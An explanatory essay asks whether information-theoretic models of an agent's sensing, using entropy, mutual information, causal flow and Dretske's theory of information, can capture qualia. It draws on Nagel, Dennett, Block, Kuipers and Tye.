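# Qualia and information: can a formal model of an agent's sensing capture what experience is like?

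## What do philosophers mean by qualia?

Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red, the smell of coffee or the ache of a stubbed toe. They are central to the long philosophical argument over how conscious experience fits into the physical world. Part of that argument concerns information. Mathematics can describe how light and sound act on an agent's senses, how the senses change its internal states, and how those states guide what it does and reports. Whether such a description could also settle what the agent's experience is like depends partly on what "qualia" means, and philosophers have used the word for several quite different things.

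Philosophers usually call what it is like for a subject to have an experience its phenomenal character. Michael Tye introduces the idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* with the example of a customer in a paint shop who looks at a bright turquoise patch and then at a dull brown one. Seeing the turquoise is very different for her from seeing the brown, so the two experiences differ in phenomenal character.

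The best-known use of the phrase "what it is like" is in Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which argues that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism. Most bats perceive by sonar. They emit high-frequency shrieks, and their brains match the outgoing sounds with the echoes to work out distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as finely as people do by sight. A human scientist can learn all of this. She can also imagine hanging upside down in an attic by day and catching insects in her mouth at dusk, but that only tells her what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does. She has nothing in her own experience from which to imagine what it is like for the bat.

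Nagel noted that his phrase "what it is like" refers to how things are for the subject, not to what an experience resembles. The phrase does not imply that people are infallible about their experiences, and he denied in a footnote that they are. He also set aside the idea that an experience is private to its owner. One person can often know and state the quality of another's experience, provided the two are similar enough for one to take up the other's point of view.

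### Four uses of one word

"Qualia" in its broadest and apparently oldest sense means phenomenal character. Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, introduced the word into philosophy in 1866, and Tye thinks he had something like this sense in mind. To have qualia in this sense is just to have experiences that are like something, and very few people would deny that we have them.

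In 1929, C. I. Lewis used the word more narrowly, for properties of sense-data, the private, picture-like items that some philosophers placed between a perceiver and the world. On their theory, a person who looks at an apple is directly aware of an inner image of the apple, and only indirectly aware of the apple itself. Tye compares this to looking at a painting of a dalmatian, where a viewer can attend both to what the painting depicts and to the blobs of paint. For Lewis, qualia were the mental counterpart of the paint. The sense-datum theory lost support during the twentieth century, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some philosophers who rejected sense-data became sceptical of qualia too. But others kept using the word, and by the second half of the century they largely used it without assuming the theory.

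In the usage that Tye calls perhaps the most common in recent years, qualia are intrinsic, non-representational properties of experiences themselves rather than of inner pictures. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has purely because of how it is in itself. The Open Encyclopedia's example is mass, in contrast with weight, which depends on gravity. A representational property concerns what a state is about, as when a belief that there is a hummingbird in the garden represents the hummingbird. On this view, the turquoise experience has a feature that the customer can notice by introspection, that alone determines what the experience is like for her, and that could vary while the experience still represented the same paint. This is a substantial theory about phenomenal character, and many philosophers reject it.

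In the strictest usage, qualia are intrinsic properties that are also non-physical, impossible to put into words, and known with no possibility of error by whoever has them.

A philosopher can say that there are no qualia without denying that turquoise looks different from brown. She may think that seeing turquoise is a process in the brain, that a rich enough vocabulary could describe it, or that the customer might misjudge whether today's turquoise looks the same as yesterday's, any of which conflicts with the strictest usage of the term. She may also reject sense-data, and she may reject intrinsic qualia because she holds that the character of the experience consists entirely in the colour it represents the paint as having. Tye advises caution with such denials for this reason, and he takes it for granted himself that there are qualia in the broad sense.

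Philosophers who accept the broad sense of "qualia" still disagree about which mental states have them. Tye's list includes perceptions, bodily sensations, emotions and moods, but thoughts are disputed. Galen Strawson has claimed that understanding a sentence has an experiential character beyond any images or sensations that come with it. Tye replies that without the inner voice, the images and the passing emotions, a thought doesn't feel like anything. The dispute matters less for a theory that begins with the senses, since both sides agree that seeing and tasting have phenomenal character.

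### The coffee tasters

Dennett (1988) attacks the word in *Quining Qualia*. (A satirical dictionary of philosophers' names defines "to quine" as to deny resolutely the existence or importance of something real or significant.) He says philosophers have traditionally believed that qualia are ineffable, so that nobody can tell another person exactly how something tastes; intrinsic; private, so that they cannot be compared between people; and directly known by the person who has them. This list doesn't require qualia to be non-physical, so his target includes materialists who think that some brain states have intrinsic, private and directly known qualities.

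Dennett accepts that conscious experience is real and has properties. He also accepts that whenever something seems one way to a person rather than another, some property of what is happening in that person makes it seem that way. He denies only that any such property is special in the four ways.

His main case concerns Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn, coffee tasters at Maxwell House whose job is to keep the flavour constant. Both men loved the coffee six years ago, but neither does now. Chase says that the coffee tastes to him as it always did, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that his standards have not changed, but that something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some later part of his tasting machinery, so the coffee no longer gives him the taste he loved.

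Either man could be mistaken. Chase's qualia may have drifted too slowly for him to notice while his standards stayed the same, Sanborn's standards may have drifted while his qualia stayed the same, or each man may have changed a little in both ways. Experiments would help to some extent. If Chase cannot re-identify coffees in blind tastings a few minutes apart, his claim about six years looks weak, and an abnormality early in the pathway from Sanborn's tongue would support Sanborn. But a behavioural test measures only the combined effect of two supposed factors, the taste and the man's reaction to it. When the shifts are small and mixed, no test can separate them. Introspection can't either, because Chase's opinion about his own qualia is itself a reaction, and so a product of the same two factors.

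In Dennett's next version of the case, surgeons cross the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty to him. He gradually adapts, until he passes every test as he did before the operation. Physiologists trace his recovery to a change in the process by which he compares present tastes with remembered ones. Perhaps his tastes are still abnormal and his memories have changed to match them. Or perhaps the comparison takes place before the taste arises, and his old tastes are back. Chase cannot tell which, and in Dennett's view a complete physiological theory could not settle the question either, since it would not identify the point in processing at which the quale is supposed to appear.

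Chase's wife suggests that disliking the coffee changes the experience, so it tastes different now. If she is right, the taste depends partly on his reactions and is not intrinsic. If she is wrong and the taste is independent of his reactions, he can only guess or learn from tests whether it has stayed the same, so he does not apprehend it directly. Either way, he has to give up one of the traditional features of qualia.

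This is a strong argument against the package, but a weaker one against phenomenal character as such. Someone who agrees with Nagel that people can be wrong about their experiences can accept everything Dennett concludes about Chase's last six years and still hold that the coffee tastes like something to Chase this morning. Dennett anticipated this response. He replied that if nothing follows from a person's knowledge of "how it is with me right now", not even whether he is in Chase's position or Sanborn's, it is unclear what he gains by claiming it. This reply is strongest when the comparison depends on memory. The customer with a turquoise patch and a brown patch side by side doesn't need to remember past experiences to compare them, and much follows from her claim that they look different. Dennett would accept that difference as real and describe it in terms of what her two states dispose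 her to do and judge. The remaining disagreement is about whether that description captures the whole difference.

Dennett also used information theory to offer a replacement for ineffability. Two spies who have never met can identify each other if each carries half of a torn Jello box. The torn edge is too complex to forge from a description, and the only practical way to specify its shape is to hold up the other half. Dennett proposed that a perceptual state works much like a torn edge. It responds to a property of the world that is too intricate to describe in words, and its owner can pick out that property only as the one to which *this* state responds. The difficulty is practical, and training can reduce it. A bass guitar string plucked open sounds like a single, simple note, though it contains overtones. After a listener has isolated the octave harmonic by touching the string lightly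 over the octave fret, she can hear that same overtone in the open note.

### Experience and access

*On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) separates phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Ned Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to it with synonyms and examples. He defines access consciousness by the role a representation plays in the system around it. A state is access-conscious if a representation of its content is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He does not insist on speech, because he wants chimpanzees to qualify. Block holds that experience is real, but that people reason about it with premises that are true only of access consciousness.

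Blindsight shows how the confusion arises. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex typically have blind regions in their visual field. If an experimenter flashes a line in such a region and asks what the patient saw, the patient answers "nothing". Yet some patients guess reliably when asked whether the line was vertical or horizontal. They do not spontaneously use this information in reasoning or planning. Several authors had inferred that consciousness must have the function of making information available for such uses. Block objects that both kinds of consciousness are absent in the blind region. Access consciousness involves availability by definition, and the cases do not show that experience contributes to that availability.

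To separate access from experience, Block imagines a "superblindsighter", a patient who has learned to prompt himself. The knowledge that there is an X in his blind region pops into his mind, the way some people just know what time it is, and the patient insists that this is nothing like seeing an X. His visual state would give him access without visual experience. As Block says, no such patient seems to exist. To illustrate experience without access, Block describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's reading, she experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. That reading is natural, but it is open to the worry Dennett raised about Chase, because her belief that she had been hearing the drill is a judgement about the past that she makes at noon.

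Critics have questioned the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness itself. Jennifer Church, in a 1995 commentary (abstract on PhilArchive), suggests that the concept of a phenomenal property just is the concept of a property to which we have a special sort of access. Clark, in *Access and Qualia*, argues that in at least one kind of case, nobody can conceive of the facts about access holding without the experience. Atkinson and Davies (1995), in *Consciousness without conflation*, agree with Block that information-processing theories cannot fully explain phenomenal consciousness, though they find less confusion among psychologists than he does. Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, allows that the two concepts of consciousness may come to the same thing in the brain, just as "water" and "H2O" are different concepts of one substance. A model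 of information flow describes access, but the definitions leave open whether it thereby describes experience as well.

### Functionalism and the hard problem

Functionalism would close that opening. It defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. The Open Encyclopedia gives the example of pain, the state that results from cuts, burns and other injuries, produces a belief that something is wrong and a desire for relief, and leads to groaning and pulling away. A functional account of qualia adds that what pain feels like consists only in playing this role. On this view the material does not matter, so two physically very different states could feel the same. If functionalism is true, a formal model has good prospects of capturing what experience is like, because it can state causes, effects and relations. Nagel accepted that experiences have functional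 descriptions but denied that these are a complete account of them, since the same descriptions could apply to a robot that behaved like a person and experienced nothing. He added in a note that such a robot may be impossible, but that nobody could discover this merely by analysing the concept of experience.

People now usually discuss this complaint in the form David Chalmers gave it in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). He calls some problems "easy", including how a system reacts to stimuli, processes information, directs its attention and controls its behaviour. They are easy only by comparison. He guesses they will take a century or two, but he sees every reason to expect that the ordinary methods of cognitive science and neuroscience will succeed. The hard problem, which would remain even then, is to explain why any of this processing comes with experience.

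Block illustrates the point with a theory by Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who proposed that synchronised oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the sensory cortex are central to experience. When someone sees a red square moving right and a blue circle moving left, these oscillations might explain how the brain keeps "red" together with "square" and "right". But that leaves open why there should be something it is like to see red at all, and why 110 hertz should not do just as well. Philosophers raise the same problem with the thought experiments about Mary, a colour scientist raised without colour, and zombies, beings physically identical to people but without experience, and with the phrase "explanatory gap".

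### Three things to explain

Block also asks why someone with a brain just like ours could not have different experiences, or none. A theory might answer one of these questions without answering the other.

One thing to explain is why experience exists at all. Dennett imagines a winery machine that takes a sample of wine through a funnel and types out a chemical assay, along with remarks about a velvety Pinot that lacks stamina. The machine might be more accurate and consistent than human tasters, but most people still feel sure that it enjoys nothing. To explain why experience exists, a philosopher would have to identify what the machine lacks or persuade these people that it need not lack anything.

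Another question is why experiences differ, such as why turquoise looks the way it does and not the way brown does. A theorist asking this may assume that the customer has experiences and try to account for their character. Nagel had doubts about reduction but thought that some progress was possible. He proposed an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that even a being incapable of having them could understand, and he suggested trying to explain sight to a person blind from birth. He thought loose comparisons, such as that red is like the sound of a trumpet, would be of little use. Structural features of perception looked more promising to him, although he expected that they would leave something out.

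Phenomenal judgements are the beliefs and reports that people form about their own experience. Chase makes one when he claims that the coffee tastes the same as ever, and so does a philosopher who declares the look of turquoise indescribable. A report is behaviour with causes, so explaining it looks like one of Chalmers's easy problems. For illusionists, who think that experience only seems to have its special features, it is the main problem. It is less clear whose judgements need explaining. *No Problem* (2019) challenges the assumption that people in general think consciousness poses a problem, and uses a cross-cultural study to argue that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is not widespread. If that is correct, a model should not predict that every agent able to report on its own states will find its experience mysterious. It would have to explain why some people do and others, with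 much the same senses, do not.

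## How can an agent's sensing be described as a flow of information?

An information-flow model describes an agent as a set of linked random variables, which are quantities that take different values with different probabilities. In the simplest version, a stimulus S in the world produces a sensor reading X, the reading produces an internal state M, and the state produces a report R. Each variable depends directly only on the one before it, so the stimulus can affect the internal state only through the reading. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain and write it S → X → M → R.

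For Chase, the coffee taster, S is the coffee in the cup, X is the activity of his taste buds, M is the brain state this activity produces, and R is his verdict. The chain has no separate variable for how the coffee tastes to him. If the model captures the taste at all, it does so through M and its relations to the other variables.

To turn the diagram into a model, a theorist has to supply probabilities. She needs p(s), the probability of each stimulus, and p(x|s), the probability of each reading given that stimulus. She also needs p(m|x) and p(r|m) for the later steps. Multiplying them gives the probability of any combination of values:

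p(s, x, m, r) = p(s) p(x|s) p(m|x) p(r|m)

The full list of these probabilities is the joint distribution.

### Three coloured lights

Suppose an agent watches a lamp that shows red half of the time, orange a quarter of the time and blue a quarter of the time. Its sensor has three readings, r, o and b. The sensor never misreads blue, but 20% of the time it gives o for a red light, and 20% of the time it gives r for an orange one. The internal state M copies the reading, so M also takes the values r, o and b. Each light and state then occur together with these probabilities:

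| Light | State r | State o | State b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Orange | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 |

When the agent is in state r, the light is red in 89% of cases (0.40 out of 0.45). State o is less reliable, with an orange light in only 67% of cases, because red lights are so common that misread ones account for the other third.

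Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. If all outcomes are equally likely, it should grow with their number. And if someone breaks a choice into two successive choices, the uncertainties of the two steps should add up to the original, with each step weighted by how often it arises. He proved that only one formula meets all three, apart from the choice of unit:

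H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The sum runs over all possible stimuli, and H is the entropy, the average uncertainty about S. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An outcome with probability 1/2 counts for 1 bit and an outcome with probability 1/4 for 2 bits, so the lamp has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Someone finding out the colour with yes-or-no questions could ask "Is it red?" and, if the answer was no, "Is it orange?" That takes 1.5 questions on average, and no other strategy takes fewer. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. For three colours it is highest, at 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely.

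The lamp satisfies Shannon's requirement about successive choices. The choice between warm light (red or orange) and cool light (blue) has an entropy of 0.81 bits. When the light is warm, 0.92 bits of uncertainty remain about which warm colour it is. This happens three-quarters of the time, so the second choice adds an average of 0.69 bits. Together, the two choices give the lamp's total entropy of 1.5 bits.

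### How much gets through

The conditional entropy H(S|X) is the uncertainty about the stimulus that remains, on average, once the reading is known:

H(S|X) = −Σ p(s, x) log₂ p(s|x)

For the lamp, 0.50 bits remain after the reading r, 0.92 after o and none after b. Weighted by how often each reading occurs, that comes to 0.50 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which the reading has reduced the uncertainty:

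I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 bit

The exact figure is 0.998. Since M copies X, I(S;M) has the same value. Mutual information is zero if two variables are independent. It is symmetric, so knowing the light reduces uncertainty about the state by as much as knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the light.

Shannon explained why counting how often a sensor is right does not measure how much information it conveys. Suppose a line carries 1,000 equally likely 0s and 1s per second and corrupts one digit in a hundred. It transmits 919 bits per second, not 990, because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. If the line is so noisy that the output is unrelated to the input, half of the digits are still right by luck, but no information gets through. The lamp's sensor identifies 80% of the warm lights correctly, but it conveys only 0.19 of the 0.69 bits that separate red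 from orange.

Now let the agent report "warm" in states r and o, and "cool" in state b. This report is never false, but it drops whatever the state carried about red as against orange, and I(S;R) is 0.81 bits. The loss is an instance of the data-processing inequality:

I(S;X) ≥ I(S;M) ≥ I(S;R)

*Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) gives a short proof that the internal state cannot carry more information about the stimulus than the reading does. Given the reading, the state is independent of the stimulus, so the reading and the state together carry no more information about the stimulus than the reading alone. The state alone cannot carry more than the two together, so it cannot carry more than the reading. The same reasoning applies to the report. Processing doesn't always lose information, though. If someone tosses a coin many times to find out which of two known biases it has,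 the number of heads is as informative about the bias as the whole sequence of tosses.

The lost bits lead to errors. A listener who hears only "warm" or "cool" has 0.69 bits of uncertainty left, and Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, implies that she will misidentify at least 13% of the lights. Even her best policy, guessing red whenever she hears "warm", makes her wrong about every orange light, or 25% of the time. Someone who could inspect M directly would be wrong 15% of the time.

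An experimenter who relies on reports can therefore underestimate how much information an internal state carries about a stimulus, but she can't overestimate it if the chain is correct and her figures are accurate. Block's blindsight patients, for example, say they see "nothing" when shown a line. That answer conveys no information about the line, but their reliable guesses show that some internal state carries some. If they are right that they don't see the line, an internal state can carry information about a stimulus without the agent experiencing that stimulus.

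### Learning the frequencies

An agent has to estimate its input statistics, the frequencies and correlations of what it samples, by counting. After 100 lights, the share of r readings will typically be within about 5 percentage points of the true 45%, and after 10,000 lights, within about half a point.

This works if the source is what Shannon calls ergodic, meaning roughly that all long sequences from it have the same statistics. He contrasts this with a mixed source, in which chance selects one of several sources at the start and that source produces the whole sequence. An agent that spends its life in one of two rooms, each with a differently programmed lamp, faces a mixed source. However long it counts, it learns only the frequencies in its own room, not those across both rooms.

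The agent also counts only its readings, not the lights themselves. It finds that r, o and b make up 45%, 30% and 25% of its readings, but a lamp that showed red, orange and blue in those proportions to a perfect sensor would produce the same counts. If the agent knows its sensor's error rates, it can work backwards to the true frequencies of 50%, 25% and 25%. Otherwise it needs other evidence about the lights. An experimenter who can see both the lamp and the sensor can fill in the table directly. The mutual information between the light and the agent's state is therefore a fact about the agent that an outsider can measure but the agent may be unable to work out.

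### An agent that chooses its inputs

An agent's actions also affect what it senses next. Suppose the agent can look at the same light twice, with independent errors. If it remembers both readings, it has 1.12 bits of information about the light instead of 1.0. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits what an agent can extract from a reading but not how many readings it can take.

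The second look helps only an agent with memory. *Empowerment* (2013) distinguishes agents whose actions depend only on the current sensor reading from agents that can also use stored readings. It defines an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to its later sensor readings. Capacity is the most information that a channel can convey, on average, under any choice of input frequencies. If our agent had three buttons, one for each colour of light, its empowerment would be the capacity of its sensor. Shannon derived a formula for this type of channel, in which noise never affects one symbol but can swap the other two. With errors of 20%, the formula gives 1.15 bits, which the agent would reach by pressing blue about 45% of the time and splitting the rest equally between red and orange. With the lamp's own frequencies, the same sensor conveys 1.0 bit, and if the lamp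 showed only blue, it would convey none. Mutual information therefore depends on both the sensor and its surroundings, so an agent that can change its surroundings can change the mutual information.

The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers built a fuller model of this loop. Kuipers, in *Consciousness* (2005), began with a robot in a world where nothing else changes, and then extended the model to a changing world. His letters differ from the ones used so far. The sensor reading is z, the internal state is m, and x is the state of the robot's body. There are two equations for the world and four for the agent:

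- [ẋ, ẇ] = F(x, w, u). The robot's body (x) and the rest of the world (w) change at rates that depend on their present states and on the signals (u) that the robot sends to its motors.
- z = G(x, w). What the sensors receive depends on the body and the world.
- mₖ = τₖ(z). A "tracker" τₖ follows one part of the sensory stream, such as the image of a pedestrian, and keeps a description of it up to date.
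- m := Update(m, z). The agent revises its overall internal state.
- Hᵢ := Select(m, z). The agent picks a control law, such as a rule for following a wall. (Hᵢ has nothing to do with entropy.)
- u = Hᵢ(z, m). The control law sets the motor signals, which feed back into the first equation.

The agent does not know F or G. It does not even have direct access to the position of its own body. It can use only z, the signals it sends, and what it has stored.

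Kuipers (2008), in *Drinking from the firehose of experience*, describes an experiment in which he and a colleague, Pierce, gave a simulated robot sensors and motors without telling it what any of them did. The robot moved at random and recorded its sensor readings. It then grouped sensors whose values had similar histograms, and within each group it treated strongly correlated sensors as similar. By placing similar sensors close together in space, it recovered the structure of a ring of range sensors. Next it worked out which motor signals produced which patterns of change across the ring, and used this to learn to follow walls. The input statistics of a moving agent therefore contain a good deal of information about both its body and its surroundings.

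The stream is large. A pair of colour cameras with 640 × 480 pixels, 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second produces 442 megabits per second, and Kuipers cites an estimate of about 10 megabits per second for a human retina. The camera figure counts binary digits, so it is only an upper limit on the entropy. Much of the stream is predictable, because neighbouring pixels and successive frames are usually similar. Shannon found the same sort of redundancy in written English and estimated it at roughly 50%.

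Other modellers write the loop out moment by moment. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), the state of the environment produces a sensor value, which shapes the agent's next memory state. That memory state produces an action, which helps to produce the environment's next state. Memory and action have separate steps here, whereas *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) combines them in a single transition. In both models, an action affects only what comes later, so the loop becomes a chain of cause and effect with no circles.

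### Correlation and cause

Once an agent acts, mutual information can overstate how much it senses. Suppose our agent has its sensor switched off and presses its three buttons at random, so that red, orange and blue come up with the original frequencies. If it remembers which button it pressed, its memory shares 1.5 bits with the light, more than the sensor could have conveyed. The memory matches the light because the button press caused both, even though no information passed from the light to the agent.

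Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, propose a measure that avoids this mistake. They compare it to pouring dye into a river to find out where the water goes. Instead of observing which values of A and B occur together, one sets A by hand and sees what happens to B. Writing do(a) for setting A to the value a, the information flow from A to B is:

I(A → B) = Σ p(a) Σ p(b|do(a)) log₂ [ p(b|do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(b|do(a′)) ]

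The first sum runs over the values of A and the second over the values of B. The denominator is the probability that B would have the value b if someone set A at random, choosing each value with its usual frequency. If setting A makes no difference to B, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the flow are both 0.

In the original chain without buttons, the measure agrees with mutual information in the forward direction. An experimenter who controls the lamp finds the same error rates as before, so the flow from S to M is 1.0 bit. But if she sets M to b directly, the lamp does not turn blue, and the flow from M to S is zero. With the buttons and the disconnected sensor, the flow from the light to the memory is also zero.

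One node can also influence another without sharing information with it. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, two nodes copy a coin toss, and a final node outputs 1 if the copies differ and 0 if they agree. The copies always agree, so the output is always 0 and shares no information with the toss. But if someone holds one copy fixed, the toss determines the output, and the flow is 1 bit.

In another of their examples, which matters more for a theory of mind, two nodes start in opposite states, one at 0 and the other at 1, and both change state at every step. In one version, each node copies the other's last state. In the second, each node reverses its own last state. Both versions produce the same sequence, so no calculation from the observed probabilities can tell them apart. But if we intervene to hold the receiving node's own past fixed, the flow from one node to the other is 1 bit in the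 first version and zero in the second. So even a complete record of what happened in an agent's senses and brain might not be enough to determine how its parts affect one another. If what an experience is like depends on causal structure, a theorist will need to know what would have happened under other conditions as well as what did happen.

There are alternatives to Ay and Polani's formula for counting causal influence in bits. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) lists conditions that a measure of causal strength should meet and argues that information flow violates them even in networks of three nodes or fewer. It proposes a measure that intervenes on the connections between nodes rather than on the nodes themselves. Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, has since proposed a revised version of mutual information. The choice of measure affects the number assigned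 to an influence in a complicated network, but shared information is still not enough to show that an influence exists.

### What the bits count

Shannon designed his theory for telegraphs, telephones and television. He noted that messages often have meaning, but wrote that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". The engineer has to build a system that works for whichever message the sender chooses from a set of possible messages. Entropy and mutual information depend only on how many alternatives there are, how probable each one is, and how reliably the value of one variable indicates the value of another.

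These totals therefore don't depend on what the alternatives are. Suppose we replace red, orange and blue with the smells of lemon, lime and coffee, keep the frequencies the same, and have the agent confuse lemon with lime 20% of the time. The entropy is still 1.5 bits, and 1.0 bit still reaches the internal state. Relabelling the states, for instance by swapping r and b throughout, doesn't change the totals either. Since the totals can be the same for sight and smell, they can't determine what an experience is like. The joint distribution they are calculated from also shows which states are easily confused, in this case r and o but not b. We can learn something from this pattern about how the qualities are related, but it too is the same for the lights and the smells.

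Kuipers tried to use the amount of information alone to explain why seeing an apple feels more vivid than remembering it, and why remembering it feels more vivid than reading about someone else's apple. He argued that the amount falls at each step. The sight of the apple draws on the full sensory stream, a memory holds only fragments of it, and the written word "apple" takes a few dozen bits. This fits his three cases, but a screen of random static has far more entropy than a picture of an apple, because no pixel helps to predict any other, and few people would call the static more vivid. Kuipers could reply that static gives a tracker nothing to follow, and that only information bound to a tracked object counts. Vividness would then depend on how the agent organises the stream as well as on the number of bits in it.

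In 2005 Kuipers claimed that a robot whose internal processing matched the model would be genuinely conscious, but admitted that the equations do not help anyone to know what it feels like to be that robot. In *Sneaking Up On the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Kuipers (2007) added that a high-volume loop of sensing and action is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The agent also seems to need a coherent running narrative of its recent experience. In 2008 he wrote that he had not solved the hard problem, and suggested that it might not be a real question. Perhaps experience is just the operation of a complex enough information-processing mechanism, in which case a thermostat is too simple to have any that anyone would recognise. He did not derive this possibility from the equations.

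In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, which discusses Shannon's theory, Weaver warned against confusing information with meaning, since a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. But he added that the engineering side of communication may still be relevant to the semantic side. The philosopher Fred Dretske later used Shannon's ideas to build a theory of what mental states are about.

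## Are qualia the information that the senses carry about the world?

An agent that watches coloured lights and one that sniffs lemons and coffee can receive the same amount of Shannon information. One way to distinguish them is to consider also what their states are about. Red and the smell of lemon are different properties, so a state that carries information about one differs from a state that carries information about the other, even when the amounts are equal. Representationalism builds on this idea, holding that the felt quality of an experience consists in what the experience represents. On this theory, the turquoise that the customer in the paint shop notices is a property that her experience attributes to the paint, so there is no need to look for it in her head.

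### What a single signal carries

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarised the theory of information from his book of two years earlier. He thought Shannon's averages were no use for explaining what a mental state is about. For example, if a woman learns that her grandmother has had a stroke and that her daughter is getting married, an engineer can average the number of bits in the two messages but not their content.

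Dretske kept the conditional probabilities that lie behind the averages, and used them to define the content of a single signal. A signal m carries the information that s is F if and only if:

P(s is F | m, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here s is the thing the signal is about, F is a property, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal must make it certain that s is F, and k alone must leave it uncertain.

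In the example of the three lights, state b raises the probability of a blue light from 25% to 100%, so it carries the information that the light is blue. State r makes a red light only 89% probable, so it does not carry the information that the light is red, even though it cuts the uncertainty about the colour from 1.5 bits to 0.5. States r and o both make it certain only that the light is red or orange, so on Dretske's definition they carry the same information about the light. If the agent's colour qualia were this information, r and o would feel the same. Background knowledge can change what information a state carries. If the agent knows that the orange bulb has burnt out, both r and o carry the information that the light is red.

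Dretske required certainty because a lower threshold, such as 90%, creates problems. At that threshold, a signal that made it 91% probable that a ball is red and 91% probable that it is heavy would carry both pieces of information. But it might not carry the information that the ball is both red and heavy, because the probability of the two together could be below 90%. Information could also be lost along a chain in which every link transmits it, since the probability across two links that each reach 91% can be as low as 83%. This conflicts with what Dretske called the xerox principle, that a perfect copy of a copy carries whatever information the original carried. He also saw no natural place to put a lower threshold. Even at 94%, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

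Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, calls the demand for a probability of 1 a mistake, though not one that ruins the general plan. To the objection that no real sense organ makes anything certain, Dretske replies that every measurement takes some conditions for granted. The spring in a voltmeter might weaken, but an engineer reading the needle assumes that the spring is sound. Dretske admits that the choice of what to take for granted is partly pragmatic. His reply works for state b, whose perfect record assumes that the sensor is not broken, but it helps little with state r, because the sensor confuses red with orange one time in five even when it is working normally.

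The probabilities also have to reflect laws, not coincidences. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room, but not about another room that happens to be equally warm, because the reading does not depend on the other room. An agent that can only count its readings may not be able to tell a law from a long coincidence.

Dretske placed experience early in the processing of information. Someone who glances around a room may see 28 people without believing there are 28, because she has not counted them. Her experience carries that information in what he calls analog form, along with many details of colour, size and position, as a photograph does. When she looks at a bowl of fruit and comes to believe that one item is an apple, she keeps that piece of information and discards the rest. Dretske held that the discarded detail makes the experience phenomenally rich.

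### Making room for error

Nothing can carry false information on this definition. If the agent goes into state r in front of an orange light, r carries only the true information that the light is red or orange. But experiences can be wrong. After a flash bulb goes off, a person may see a green spot in the air when nothing in the room is green, and nothing in her brain is green either. It is hard to say what in the world the green she experiences would be information about.

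Dretske had already explained false belief by arguing that a type of brain state acquires, through learning, the role of carrying a certain kind of information, and that particular instances of it can fail in that role. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) he also used function to explain how experience can misrepresent the world. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it gets that function through evolutionary selection or learning. A fuel gauge stuck at half full carries no information about the petrol level, but it misrepresents the level when the tank is empty, because its makers designed it to indicate how much petrol is left.

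Suppose evolution selected state r to indicate red. The state then represents red whenever it occurs, and it misrepresents the light in the 11% of cases where the light is orange. Since r no longer has to make red certain, r and o can represent different colours, and the agent's red and orange experiences can differ. The green spot is also a misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) explains that, on this view, the person's visual system represents a non-existent green blob as being in the room, just as someone can believe in a god who does not exist. The view therefore doesn't require a green object in her brain or in some non-physical realm.

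Once functions are added to an information-flow model, the joint distribution no longer settles what a state represents. Suppose the agent's ancestors found food under red lights but not under orange ones. The function of r is then plausibly to indicate red. If they found food under both, its function might be to indicate warm light, and r in front of an orange light would not be an error. Today's lights, the agent's internal states and how often each light produces each state could be the same in both cases, so a modeller would have to find out why the agent has r to know what it represents.

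### Which representations have a felt quality?

A message in Morse code can represent red without anyone experiencing red, so representationalists need a further condition. Dretske required the representation to be sensory and "systemic", meaning roughly that its function comes from its sensory system rather than from what the individual has learned.

Michael Tye, who also defended representationalism in 1995, requires the content to be nonconceptual and "poised". Content is nonconceptual if a subject can represent it without having the concepts needed to describe it. An adult who recognises a telescope and a child who has never heard of one can have very similar visual experiences, because their visual systems represent the same surfaces, edges and colours. Content is poised if it is available to directly affect beliefs and desires, or simpler states that work like them.

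In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye uses this condition to decide which organisms have qualia. A Venus flytrap responds to flies, so some of its states carry information about them. But if flies began to carry a substance that made the plants ill, the plants would keep snapping at them. A flytrap has no beliefs or desires for the information to affect, so Tye concludes that it feels nothing. He treats blindsight similarly, because information from the blind region of the patients' visual field is not available to their beliefs in the normal way.

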